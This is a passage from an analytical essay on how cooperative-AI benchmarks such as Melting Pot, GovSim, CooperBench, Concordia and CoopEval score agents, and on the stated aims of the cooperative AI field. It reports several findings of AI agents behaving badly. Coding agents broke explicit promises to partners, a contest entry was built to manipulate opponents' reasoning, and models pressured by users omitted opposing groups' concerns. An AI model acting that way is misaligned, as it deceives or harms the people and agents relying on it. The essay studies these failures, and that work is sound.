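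Another group of benchmarks gives all players the same score. In the card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the team has to play cards in the right order with only a few hints. In Overcooked, players share a kitchen and earn points for the dishes they serve. Pant and Yu (2026) point out in *Coopetition-Gym v1* that in such games the best result for the group is also the best for each player, so these benchmarks fit the cooperative prescriptive aim.

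The choice of partners still matters. Hanabi programs that train in self-play can develop private conventions, such as treating a hint about colour as an instruction to play a certain card. These conventions fail with a partner who has learned different ones, so researchers began to test agents with partners they had not met in training. Gemp and colleagues describe Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains an Overcooked agent with a varied set of artificial partners. The agent worked well with new programs and with people, although it trained without human data.

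Joel Leibo and colleagues extended this kind of test to mixed-motive games in 2021 with Melting Pot, a collection of simple video games for reinforcement learners. Each test combines a *focal population*, the agents under evaluation, with a *background population*, agents that the benchmark's designers trained in advance. Researchers may train their agents in a game as much as they like, but not with the background agents that will appear in the test. In "resident" tests the focal agents are the majority, and in "visitor" tests they are a minority. The score is the *focal per-capita return*, which is the average payoff of the focal agents and excludes what the background agents earn.

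This score suits a company that will release many copies of an agent among other people's agents. The company wants its copies to cooperate when they meet each other, but it has no direct interest in how much reward other people's agents get. Melting Pot therefore combines the two prescriptive aims, and the balance between them depends on how many of the other players are copies.

Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot to measure how well agents generalise to interactions with unfamiliar agents, and the score can support claims about that. Rakshit Trivedi and colleagues drew a larger conclusion in their 2024 paper on a contest based on Melting Pot, whose title referred to "generalized cooperative intelligence". That conclusion requires a high score to indicate cooperation, which it doesn't always do.

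### An exploiter among cooperators

Suppose a benchmark tests agents in the prisoner's dilemma, both against opponents that always cooperate and against copies of themselves. It compares two agents, an exploiter that always defects and one that always cooperates.

| Average per round | Among unconditional cooperators | With its copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploiter's own payoff** | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperator's own payoff** | 3 | 3 |
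| **Pair's total with an exploiter** | 5 | 2 |
| **Pair's total with a cooperator** | 6 | 6 |

If a share $p$ of the tests are of the first kind, the exploiter's average score is

$$5p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 4p,$$

while the cooperator always scores 3. The exploiter comes first when $p$ is more than 1/2. The pair's total is higher with the cooperator in both kinds of test, so by that measure the cooperator wins at every value of $p$. A benchmark's designers can therefore reverse the ranking by adding more tests of one kind, without changing either agent or the game.

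Resident tests in the style of Melting Pot favor the exploiter even more, because they include a few background agents. If four focal exploiters and one unconditional cooperator all play each other in pairs, each exploiter meets three copies of itself and the cooperator, so it averages 2 instead of 1. The exploiter then comes first overall if more than a third of the tests are visits to unconditional cooperators.

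The designers can prevent this by using background agents that retaliate. An exploiter would do badly in a visitor test full of tit-for-tat players, for example. Melting Pot has many background populations, some more forgiving than others, and the overall ranking depends partly on the mixture.

A benchmark can also report results for more than one measure. Pant and Yu's platform can train the same algorithm in the same game for its own payoff, for a weighted mixture of its own and its partners' payoffs, or for a fully cooperative reward. They ran 16 algorithms in 20 games under all three settings. They consider this comparison the platform's main method because an algorithm's rank can depend on how much weight its reward gives to other players.

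### Groups of copies and pairs of programmers

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores the whole group. In its best-known scenario, five language-model agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month for 12 months, they decide how much to catch and then discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's limit, unless fewer than 5 tonnes are left, in which case it collapses.

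The five agents can take a total of 50 tonnes a month from a full lake indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes will double. Each agent then gets 120 tonnes over the year, compared with 20 if they empty the lake in the first month. Piatti and colleagues recorded how long the fish lasted, how much the group caught and how equally it divided the catch. They needed all three measures, because a group that caught nothing would still get the highest score for survival.

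Most of the models overfished. The best model's groups kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs. Survival improved when the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everybody did the same, and when the agents could communicate.

The five agents in a standard GovSim run are copies of one model, so the scores measure how well a society of such copies does. That matters to somebody deciding whether to let a model manage a shared resource, but it does not show how one copy would do among less restrained agents. Like the unconditional cooperator in the table, a model that always took its fair share might be exploited by such agents, even though it would get top scores in GovSim.

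*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores pairs of coding agents as a team. The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent receives a description of one feature to add, works on its own copy of the code and can send messages to its partner. The two features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks their reference solutions conflict if merged directly. At the end, the researchers merge the agents' changes and run the tests for both features. If the changes can't be merged, or if any test fails, both agents fail.

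Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent building both features alone. Exchanging messages reduced conflicts between the two agents' changes but did not raise the success rate. Many messages were vague or came too late, and some agents broke explicit promises.

Comparing the team with a single agent improves on a plain team score. A low score in Hanabi could mean that the players are bad at Hanabi, but in CooperBench one agent could often do the whole job alone, so much of the loss must come from dividing the work. Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents need more "social intelligence", which they define to include negotiation. CooperBench tests only part of this, because neither agent can gain from its partner's failure and there is little to negotiate about except the division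 of labour. An agent with a perfect score could still bargain ruthlessly when its interests conflict with its partner's.

### Concordia's condition

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, tried to solve the exploiter problem directly. In 2024 they organised a contest for language-model agents as a successor to Melting Pot. 25 teams entered, all using the same small language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as prompts and memory. Agents described their intended actions in words, and another language model, the game master, decided what happened.

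There were five settings. Merchants haggled over the price of fruit, friends chose which pub to visit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show played small games including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. As in Melting Pot, agents were tested as both residents and visitors, and they had not seen the final scenarios in advance.

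Smith and colleagues wanted an agent's own success to be evidence of cooperation, so they proposed using only settings in which an agent performs well "if (and only if)" it takes opportunities for mutual gain. In such settings, an exploiter can't come first, and designers can score agents by individual payoffs without deciding how much one agent's gain is worth compared with another's.

The condition is demanding, however, because its "only if" half rules out unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, since an exploiter earns 5 from them. Yet Smith and colleagues list "naive altruism" among the patterns of human behaviour that inspired their background agents. They say they chose these agents so that each scenario as a whole would still reward cooperation, which is possible if, for example, other players punish exploiters. They also acknowledge that the final scenarios contained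 multiple opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. Some of those scenarios included background agents that offered no chance to cooperate, to test whether the entries would adapt. An entry could do well in these only by protecting itself.

The strike has a similar problem. If enough workers strike, the boss raises everyone's wages, including those of workers who stayed on the job and kept earning. A visitor among committed strikers could therefore do best by working. That depends on how the others respond, and Smith and colleagues say only that defection "typically" led to lower individual performance.

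Haggling fails the other half of the condition. Suppose a seller paid 1 coin for fruit that is worth 5 to the buyer. Any price in between produces the same joint gain of 4 coins. At a price of 4.5 the seller gains 3.5 and the buyer 0.5, and at 1.5 these gains are reversed. In both cases one agent scores seven times as much as the other, although together they have realised the whole joint gain. An agent needs a deal to score well, but the rest of its score measures bargaining skill. The contest's label for negotiation describes it as achieving the best outcome possible for oneself through communication.

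The contest's scoring is also less clear than it should be. In the general protocol, the score is based on the proportion of agents in the population that play jointly cooperative strategies, but in the contest details, the final ranking depends on each agent's average returns. The two measures would agree if the condition held exactly. They differ in the haggling example because both merchants cooperate in making the deal.

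The entrants seem to have drawn different conclusions about what the contest rewarded. The winner looked for common ground with other agents "while not forgetting personal expected profit". Another team built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning and described the environment as zero-sum. A third designed its agent to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. This is sensible in resident tests, but success there is little evidence of cooperation with strangers.

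After Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 and 1 were the theoretical minimum and maximum in each scenario, the average entry scored 0.426. Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline "rational agent". Smith and colleagues conclude that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially in scenarios that required persuasion or enforcing norms. That may be right, but the average is hard to interpret. If the maximum for a merchant is a deal that leaves the other side with nothing, two merchants who divide the gain equally will each score about 0.5. Several teams also said their agents scored markedly higher on the practice scenarios, so overfitting may explain some of the shortfall.

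Some evidence suggests that cooperation generally helped agents score well. Smith and colleagues had a language model rate the agents on traits such as fairness, empathy and consistency, and the ratings correlated with returns. But a correlation across the contest is much weaker than an "if and only if" condition that holds in each scenario. The designers could test the condition by running a deliberate exploiter and a reliable conditional cooperator through every scenario, then remove or repair those in which the exploiter scored more. Until they do, the most cautious reading is that Concordia measures how well an agent serves its own interests in settings where cooperation usually helps.

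### Two uses for the same payoffs

Tewolde and colleagues started with four games in which selfish players would not cooperate. They had six language models play in every possible match-up, first in the plain games and then with repetition, reputations, mediators or contracts added.

In the plain games, all six models defected throughout, which Tewolde and colleagues regard as a safety concern. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every model would get full marks for defecting on a benchmark of individual success. The models chose well for themselves but produced a bad result for the group, and only the group result is a reason to change the rules.

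CoopEval states two uses. For agent developers, a model's average payoff shows how well it recognises when cooperation is worthwhile. The Gemini 3 models did best overall. For designers of marketplaces or protocols, the average payoff across all models shows how well a set of rules works. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models, while the benefits of repetition fell drastically when the co-players varied.

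Both averages come from the same matches, but one helps developers choose models and the other helps marketplaces choose rules. These decisions are separate because a developer can't set the rules of most marketplaces, and a marketplace usually can't control which models its users bring. CoopEval is meant to guide both choices, unlike the studies that only report how models play matrix games.

Tewolde and colleagues also used the replicator equation to simulate what would happen if models that earned more became more common. Under the added rules, this selection for individual payoff made cooperation more frequent. Concordia's designers had to assume that individual success and mutual gain would go together in their settings, whereas Tewolde and colleagues checked this in theirs and showed that it doesn't hold in the plain games.

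### Able to cooperate, or inclined to

An agent's payoff does not show why the agent earned it. The coding agents that broke their promises in CooperBench may have lost track of them, in which case they lacked a *cooperative capability*, the ability to bring about joint gains. They may instead have given the promises little weight, in which case they lacked a *cooperative disposition*, a tendency to bring about joint gains. Better memory would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

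In *Capability Is Not Propensity* (August 2026), Shah, Kartik and Karkar tried to measure capability separately from disposition, which they call "propensity". Their test has ten invented civic disputes over issues such as bike lanes, police cameras and the site of a homeless shelter. Each dispute has four groups of stakeholders, and a user asks the model for help on behalf of one side. The test has no other agents and no game payoffs. Another language model rates each answer, mostly on scales from 1 to 5, for qualities such as how far it helps with manipulation and how well it preserves dissenting concerns.

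To test capability, the researchers asked for a fair compromise with safeguards. Only the two Claude models took this part of the test in full, and both scored at or near the maximum. To test disposition, they varied how the user asked for help with a one-sided case. In the mildest version, the user wanted a strong statement that was open about another group's main concern. In the second, the user asked for the sharpest framing, brief caveats and less space for the opposition. In the third, the user wanted to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed.

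| | Manipulation, open advocacy | Manipulation, brief caveats | Dissent preserved, open advocacy | Dissent preserved, brief caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku** | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| **Gemma 4B** | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| **Qwen 1.5B** | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Across all seven models, the request for brief caveats raised the manipulation rating by 1.17 points on average and lowered the dissent rating by 1.67. A cruder check that did not use a judge gave a consistent result, with the share of answers that mentioned all four groups falling from 83% to 41%.

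Claude Haiku's results are the clearest case for separating the two. It refused or redirected every request to invent a consensus, so a test that used only those requests would have shown no problem. But when the user asked more politely, it still left out much of the opposition's case. Qwen 1.5B, the smallest model, had the lowest manipulation rating under the same pressure. It had never been good at representing dissent, though, so its low rating may reflect limited ability more than good character.

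Shah and colleagues also tried a short system prompt that instructed models to identify the people affected and to keep opposing concerns in view. The prompt lowered GPT-5.4's manipulation rating from 2.1 to 1.3 and raised its dissent rating from 3.2 to 4.4, which suggests that the model was already capable of writing the fairer answer.

The study is a pilot with ten scenarios and a Claude model as its main judge, though a second judge mostly gave similar ratings. Its scale also includes a normative judgement. When an assistant shortens caveats at a user's request, Shah and colleagues count the loss to the other groups as a failure of cooperation. But the user may have only two minutes to speak at a council meeting, and the assistant is doing what the user wants. The choice is defensible and brings in people whom most game-based benchmarks leave out, but a judge who gave more weight to the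 user's wishes could score the same answers differently.

The table lists the aim that each scoring rule serves, which is sometimes narrower than the claim in the last column.

| Benchmark | Quantity scored | Aim served | Claim made |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Axelrod's tournaments** | A program's own points against the other entries and a copy | Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How to play effectively; later, how cooperation evolves and why it pays |
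| **GAMUT comparisons** | An algorithm's own payoff against published algorithms | Prescriptive, non-cooperative | The algorithm performs well across many games |
| **Hanabi and Overcooked** | The team's shared score | Prescriptive, cooperative | Agents can coordinate with copies or with new partners |
| **Melting Pot** | Average payoff of the focal agents only | Both prescriptive aims, depending on the share of copies | Agents generalise to unfamiliar company |
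| **GovSim** | Survival, catch and equality in a group of copies | Descriptive, with normative measures of the group's outcome | Most models fail to sustain a shared resource |
| **Concordia** | Individual returns, or the share of agents cooperating | Prescriptive, non-cooperative, unless its condition holds | Agents' general cooperative intelligence |
| **CooperBench** | Joint pass or fail on the merged code | Prescriptive, cooperative | Coding agents lack the social intelligence to be good teammates |
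| **CoopEval** | Each model's payoff, and the average for all models | Prescriptive, non-cooperative for developers; joint welfare for designers of rules | Which models reason well and which rules sustain cooperation |
| **Shah and colleagues' civic test** | A judge's ratings of manipulation, dissent and usefulness | Descriptive, on a normative scale | A cooperative capability does not guarantee the disposition |

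## What cooperative AI research says it is for

Many of the newer benchmarks belong to cooperative AI, a field whose founders and funders have written down what they want it to achieve. A benchmark's designers can choose a suitable score only if they know whether they are trying to describe, judge or advise, so it matters whether these agendas distinguish between those aims.

### A field named after its purpose

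Dafoe and colleagues chose the name "cooperative AI" partly to state a goal, which is for people and machines to "find ways to improve their joint welfare". They pointed out that the purpose of the research isn't clear from labels such as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory".

Joint welfare is a normative standard, and the 2020 paper lists several kinds of work that could serve it. Researchers could build agents that are able to cooperate, build tools that help whole populations cooperate, or study cooperation for insight. Building agents and tools is prescriptive, while much of the research for insight would be descriptive, such as modelling how a society works. The paper therefore has all three aims, which is reasonable when proposing a field, but someone planning a single experiment would still have to choose among them.

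They called for a precise scope to keep the name from acquiring "an amorphous cloud of meaning". But the scope they then described covers cooperation among machines, among people, and between the two, and includes mechanism design, language translation and collaboration software. They conceded that this might look too broad.

Their most exact statement is in a footnote, which defines cooperation as reaching a Pareto-better outcome when the players could have ended up with a worse one. By this standard, Ann and Ben cooperate if they open any of their three businesses instead of walking away. The definition is precise because it doesn't cover the choice between the businesses, for which measures of joint welfare give different rankings.

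The field also "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given". Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that works for them, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between parties whose preferences all count. If alignment succeeds, a person and their assistant have pure common interest, and the difficult bargaining is with other people and their assistants. An agent may still have to find out what the others want, which Dafoe and colleagues count as a cooperative skill. They also note that people may not fully know their own preferences.

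They supported their case for a new field partly by counting citations. They suspected that machine learning researchers paid too much attention to games like chess, in which the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers by how far the players' interests conflicted, then looked at which fields cited them. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

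The gap is wide enough that it would probably remain even if the keywords were quite inaccurate. But it is a gap between fields, and at least 85% of the machine learning citations still went to other multi-agent papers. Counting games also doesn't show what researchers used them for. A paper on the prisoner's dilemma counts as mixed-motive whether the goal was to predict how students play, find an equilibrium or build an agent that exploits its opponents. Dafoe and colleagues were complaining about the choice of games, not about the unstated questions that Shoham and colleagues had criticized.

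In their review of earlier work, Dafoe and colleagues cite the 2007 paper as one of six references for "multi-agent adaptation and learning", but they don't mention its five agendas. Their way of dividing up the research doesn't seem to be a response to that paper.

### One driver or all the traffic

The division closest to the old agendas is based on whose welfare the researcher cares about most. Researchers who take the *individual perspective* study how one agent can reach its goals among others, usually by becoming better at cooperating. Those who take the *planner perspective* study how a whole population can do well, usually with the help of rules, norms or institutions.

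Dafoe and colleagues illustrate both the individual and the planner perspective with examples from traffic. Car A wants to cross several busy lanes, and car B will make room only if A commits to moving on and not staying in B's lane. An engineer working on A takes the individual perspective and looks for a way to make that commitment believable. A planner might ask which congestion charge is best for people's welfare, or whether a navigation app could route everyone so that they all gain and have a reason to keep using it.

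Here is how some traffic problems fit into the two schemes:

| Task | Heading in 2007 | Heading in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Get one customer's car through traffic | Prescriptive, non-cooperative | Individual perspective |
| Route a fleet that belongs to one company | Prescriptive, cooperative | Either perspective, with pure common interest |
| Set charges for drivers with different goals | None | Planner perspective |
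| Predict how people will drive around driverless cars | Descriptive | Neither perspective |
| Check whether two makers' learning rules are in equilibrium | Equilibrium agenda | Neither perspective |
| Calculate an equilibrium of the traffic game | Computational | Neither perspective |

The planner perspective improves on the 2007 list, which had no place for someone who wants a group to do well but can't program its members, as in Tuyls and Parsons's suburb. Gordon had already added design to the list, and Dafoe and colleagues went further by making the population's welfare the purpose of design. Anyone who adopts one of their perspectives also has to say whose goals count, which the word "prescriptive" doesn't specify.

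But the perspectives only classify people who want to improve something. Dafoe and colleagues welcome research that predicts or explains, but they don't give it a separate heading or a test. They also don't set a standard of success for the individual perspective, or ask researchers to name the other agents, as Shoham and colleagues did. A car that forces its way across the lanes to get its owner home sooner has achieved its owner's goals. We might not want to call this cooperative AI, but the reason would have to come from the planner's perspective.

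Dafoe and colleagues expect the perspectives to complement each other. A planner has to understand what individuals want, and a capable individual can sometimes find a better deal by thinking about the whole group. They illustrate this with Dag Hammarskjöld, a former UN secretary-general, who argued that people in international relations should "speak for the world" instead of purely for their own countries. This is an odd example of a skill, because Hammarskjöld was asking diplomats to change their goals. A diplomat could be very good at seeing what would help the world and still use that knowledge only for one country.

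### From joint welfare to risk

The other agendas are narrower, and several aim more to prevent harm than to increase welfare. Jesse Clifton wrote the earliest, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2020, some months before the paper by Dafoe and colleagues came out. Its aim is to find technical and governance measures for "avoiding conflict between transformative AI systems", meaning systems powerful enough to change the course of civilisation. This aim is prescriptive, and the normative reason for it is explicit. The Center wants to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, and believes that threats by powerful AI systems against altruistic values could be one of the largest sources of such suffering.

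The agenda also draws on descriptive work about people and states. In a reply to a reader of the Effective Altruism Foundation's online version, Clifton writes that a state that expects to lose power relative to a rival may start a war while it is still strong, because the rival can't credibly promise to keep to a peaceful settlement later. To use this explanation of war in designing AI systems, one would also need evidence that those systems will face the same problem and respond to it similarly.

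The Center on Long-Term Risk has also claimed that making powerful systems more cooperative is valuable for everyone who wants to shape the long-run future. This is a stronger normative claim, since it is meant to apply even to people who care about things other than suffering. Pricing programs that collude show that the claim can't be true of every kind of cooperation. It is more plausible for systems that could otherwise go to war.

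*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) aims to extend game theory to "highly advanced AI agents", mainly to help them cooperate. It begins with a game in which two agents provide a service together, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and people care only about its quality. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number, or 2 if they tie.

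If both choose 7, each gets 9. But if one agent drops to 6, it gets 10. Then the other does better by dropping to 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical self-interested learning algorithms to end up at 0 too, although the agents' goals are nearly the same as ours. They give this as a reason why aligning each agent separately isn't enough.

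In the example, the equilibrium is 0, but the outcome people want is 7, and a designer who controlled both agents would simply program them to choose 7. Conitzer and Oesterheld make a similar distinction between prediction and design for games with several equilibria. Someone predicting how agents they don't control will behave would generally like to know all the equilibria, while someone building AI systems also has to get the players to coordinate on a single good one.

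Much of their research programme continues the equilibrium agenda, with a preference for cooperative results. In one case, two people each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the programs can read each other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both programs cooperate. Neither person gains by submitting anything else, because the other program would then defect. Like Brafman and Tennenholtz's learning rules, these programs form an equilibrium between their designers.

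This arrangement fails if the two programs differ by a single line, even if both are meant to cooperate. In a more robust version, each program cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that such results assume rational designers and leave open how the agent itself should learn or reason. Their aim is prescriptive, but they also note that cooperation isn't always desirable and that many of their questions could equally help someone trying to prevent it.

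Lewis Hammond and 43 other researchers, including Michael Wellman, an editor of the 2007 special issue, wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in 2025 to provide "a structured taxonomy of these risks". The taxonomy classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether we want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate by agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate by agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where we wanted competition. The taxonomy describes how things go wrong, but using it requires a normative judgement about whether cooperation is desirable. For example, whether two programs that keep to an agreement have succeeded or failed depends on whether we wanted them to cooperate.

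Sometimes that judgement is easy. One of their experiments trained one language model on American driving rules, which required it to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which required it to move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. This is plainly miscoordination, because everyone wants the emergency vehicle to get through.

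Mixed-motive games are harder. Hammond et al. define conflict in these games as any outcome that is not Pareto-efficient, which includes war and overfishing. A business worth 9 to Ann and 2 to Ben is not a conflict under this definition, however unfair Ben thinks it is.

They distinguish their work from cooperative AI, which they say mainly studies how to engineer systems that help solve cooperation problems. They concentrate on how failures happen, and they say they leave out nearly all the potential benefits of multi-agent systems. They also recommend tests and technical remedies, so the descriptive work has a prescriptive purpose.

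The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that grew out of the 2020 paper, is the field's main dedicated funder. It started with a commitment of 15 million dollars, and its mission is to improve "the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all". Improving AI is a prescriptive aim, and the benefit of all is a normative one. The charity acknowledges that an advance in cooperative AI may not be good for everyone.

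*Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, treats a 2021 *Nature* article by Dafoe and five co-authors as a starting point for the field. The article's title includes the instruction that "machines must learn to find common ground", which is a prescriptive aim for whoever builds the machines. The article presents cooperative intelligence as a central property that AI should have.

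The funder's calls for proposals are more selective than the 2020 paper. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) said that work on agents with identical goals would usually score lower, because the most important failures occur when goals differ. It generally excluded research on aligning one agent with one person. It asked for "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI", which would mean helping people cooperate to build AI. It also favoured benefits on a very large scale, and gave coordination between driverless cars, the 2020 paper's first example, as an example of something narrower.

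In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners, which include Google DeepMind, announced a research fund of up to 10 million dollars. The foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is for research to "understand, evaluate, and control risks" from large numbers of agents deployed by different people and companies. A project can show its potential impact either by advancing scientific understanding or by making the risks easier to evaluate or control, so both descriptive and prescriptive work qualify. Applicants must also show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, but none of the selection criteria mentions joint welfare.

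### Cooperative intelligence

The Cooperative AI Foundation's mission relies on the term "cooperative intelligence", which it describes as the skills required for promoting cooperation. It says that conceptualising and defining those skills will take further research. In *Cooperative AI*, a post for newcomers, a member of the foundation's staff preferred a fuller definition. By this definition, an agent is cooperatively intelligent if it can reach its own goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and alongside many kinds of other agents.

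This definition combines the individual and planner perspectives, and it works well when they agree. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.75, cooperating with Grim is best both for the agent and for the pair, so an agent that can work this out is cooperatively intelligent from both perspectives. The definition leaves open what the agent should do when the perspectives conflict, as they do against an opponent that always cooperates. If the agent defects, it earns 20 and the pair earns 20, whereas if it cooperates, it earns 12 and the pair earns 24.

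One answer is that the definition concerns only ability. An agent that can earn 12 in a way that helps both players would then be cooperatively intelligent even if it preferred to take the 20. This reading makes the definition consistent, but a company could build a very cooperatively intelligent agent that hardly ever cooperated with anyone it could exploit.

The usual list of components is similarly mixed: understanding other agents, communication, commitment and institutions. Course slides from the University of Waterloo (2025) define commitment as the ability to make credible promises when cooperation needs them, but institutions as social infrastructure, such as shared beliefs or rules. An agent can be good at using institutions, but they exist outside it, so improving them is a job for the planner.

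The skills can also do harm. The staff member's first reaction to the list was that understanding, communication and commitment are exactly what an agent needs to deceive, manipulate and extort. In the game of chicken, a driver who can credibly commit to daring will make the other yield. Dafoe and colleagues use this case to show how commitment can avert a crash, but with the payoffs used earlier, the committed driver gets 3 and the other gets 1, and if both drivers commit, they crash.

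The charity responds by supporting "differential progress", which means advancing skills that raise social welfare in many environments faster than skills that are also useful for harming others. This requires telling the two kinds of skill apart, which may be hard because a better method of making promises may also be a better method of making threats.

In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave priority to separating what agents can do from what they tend to do. Its calls *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* and *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* ask for definitions and measures of each. (A propensity is what we have been calling a disposition.) Both also ask for research on what causes these traits and for rigorous arguments about whether they are desirable. Measuring and explaining a trait are descriptive tasks, while deciding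 whether we want it is a normative one.

A cooperative disposition has to involve more than unselfishness. An agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is easy to exploit, and the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that many people would deploy one. In its course, the foundation asks students whether they would choose an AI assistant that always puts the common good first or one that looks after their own interests, and suggests that most people and companies would want the second. In another exercise, it asks why AI companies would avoid training their agents to dislike inequality unless they faced outside pressure or had an agreement with their competitors. A planner who wants cooperative agents in the world therefore has to design ones that self-interested customers will choose.

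Funding work on dispositions also fits poorly with the boundary that Dafoe and colleagues drew in 2020, under which cooperative AI takes preferences as given. The call's examples of dispositions include spite, vengefulness and valuing a certain idea of fairness, which look like preferences. A defender could reply that only *fundamental* preferences are taken as given, and that an agent may be vengeful merely because revenge deters people from cheating it. This reply is convincing for some kinds of vengefulness, but less so for an agent that cares about fairness for its own sake.

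Cecilia Tilli proposed a more detailed division in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, published in November 2025. Tilli lists 27 properties, from altruism to coerciveness, and makes no claim about which are desirable, since that depends on an agent's other properties and on where people use the agent. Under this division, researchers would study how each property affects the outcomes of interactions and, separately, to what degree a given agent has it.

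Tilli avoids relying on more rounds of the prisoner's dilemma because current agents aren't very good at pursuing goals. An agent may cooperate because it hasn't detected that defecting would give it a higher reward. Its cooperation is then poor evidence of a cooperative disposition and may disappear in a more capable successor. Tilli would still use such games to check predictions about agents whose properties are already known. Tilli acknowledges that, under the proposal, a badly defined property could make earlier results obsolete.

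### Six definitions from one paper

*Cooperative AI* was written by a staff member at the charity who had collected six descriptions of the field while preparing for a job interview there. One described cooperative AI as helping people and machines to improve their joint welfare, and others as building agents, building tools or doing research for insight. The staff member was frustrated to find no concise answer to what the field was and wasn't.

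All six phrases come from the 2020 paper, and three of them are the "central goals" in its abstract. They are therefore better evidence that one paper describes the field in several ways than that researchers disagree about how to define it. The differences still matter for deciding what to include. A study of how pedestrians behave around driverless cars fits the description about insight, but it won't improve joint welfare until someone acts on it.

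The staff member later became less frustrated after concluding that the field was too new for an agreed definition. The Cooperative AI Foundation takes a similar view of cooperative agents in a unit of its course, where it calls a formal definition "tricky" and a matter of ongoing research. Yet it also promises that students will be able to define what makes an agent cooperative by the end of the unit. It asks them to write a definition at the start and revise it when they finish.

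Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, are more worried, because they think researchers confuse cooperation with coordination. Robots that harvest a field without getting in each other's way look cooperative, but they may be following fixed routes without adapting to one another. Because people associate cooperation with morality, Nandi and Eliott fear that observers will then credit such robots with good values. They also find that some researchers have called agents cooperative because they share information, and others because they have the same reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a fixed rule counts as cooperating if it makes the cooperative move.

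Nandi and Eliott cite the 2007 paper for the point that conflicting research agendas make results hard to compare. This is much closer to the paper's argument than the passing reference by Dafoe and colleagues. Nandi and Eliott want a common set of terms and benchmarks that distinguish coordination from cooperation, but they don't propose definitions or measure how often people misread coordinated agents. Such misreading is plausible, since they cite research by Langer and colleagues which found that terminology can bias how people judge algorithmic systems.

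They also say that attempts to formalise cooperation, such as Conitzer and Oesterheld's, may overlook these problems of meaning. That criticism seems less fair, at least on the question of morality, since Conitzer and Oesterheld say in their first footnote that cooperation is sometimes undesirable. They also warn readers about a confusing term, since their work on cooperative AI relies mainly on *noncooperative* game theory. They use it because *cooperative* game theory assumes that groups of agents already have some way to enforce their agreements.

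The field's breadth may also be deliberate. Dafoe and colleagues compare founding a field to betting on where useful conversations will take place. They thought people working on markets, robots, translation and social dilemmas could learn from each other, but lacked a common goal and vocabulary. Cancer research is similarly broad. It includes people who describe how tumours grow, people who test drugs and people who argue about whom to screen, and they can all do good work without a definition that tells them apart.

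This is a reasonable defence of a young field organised around a problem, though it fits awkwardly with the call for a precise scope. A funder can't use a bet on useful conversations to decide whether a particular project belongs. Shoham and colleagues didn't object to a field having five agendas, but a single study still needs a clear aim. Cancer researchers testing a drug, for example, have to say whether they are measuring survival or tumour size.

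### Resolved or inherited

Someone who thinks that cooperative AI has resolved the old confusion could argue like this:

1. Shoham and colleagues objected to results that came without a stated question or a way to tell whether the researchers had answered it.
2. Cooperative AI has a stated purpose, and its founding paper asks researchers to consider whose goals they are serving.
3. Its later agendas separate predicting what agents will do from choosing a good outcome, and measuring a trait from deciding whether it is desirable.
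4. A field that does all this has met the objection.

The last step is doubtful because the complaint in 2007 was about individual results, and a clear agenda doesn't guarantee clear papers. Concordia's designers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, but they described one measure of success in their general protocol and ranked the contestants by another. A defender could answer that the contest took place in 2024, before the calls on capabilities and propensities, and that researchers need time to catch up, but that would make the fourth premise partly a prediction.

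Someone who thinks that the field has inherited the confusion could argue as follows:

1. A field is confused about its aims if its main terms cover aims that can conflict and it has no rule for choosing between them.
2. "Cooperative intelligence" covers both an agent's own goals and social welfare, and "joint welfare" covers several different measures.
3. These do conflict in some cases, such as when an agent meets an unconditional cooperator, or when Ann and Ben have to pick a business.
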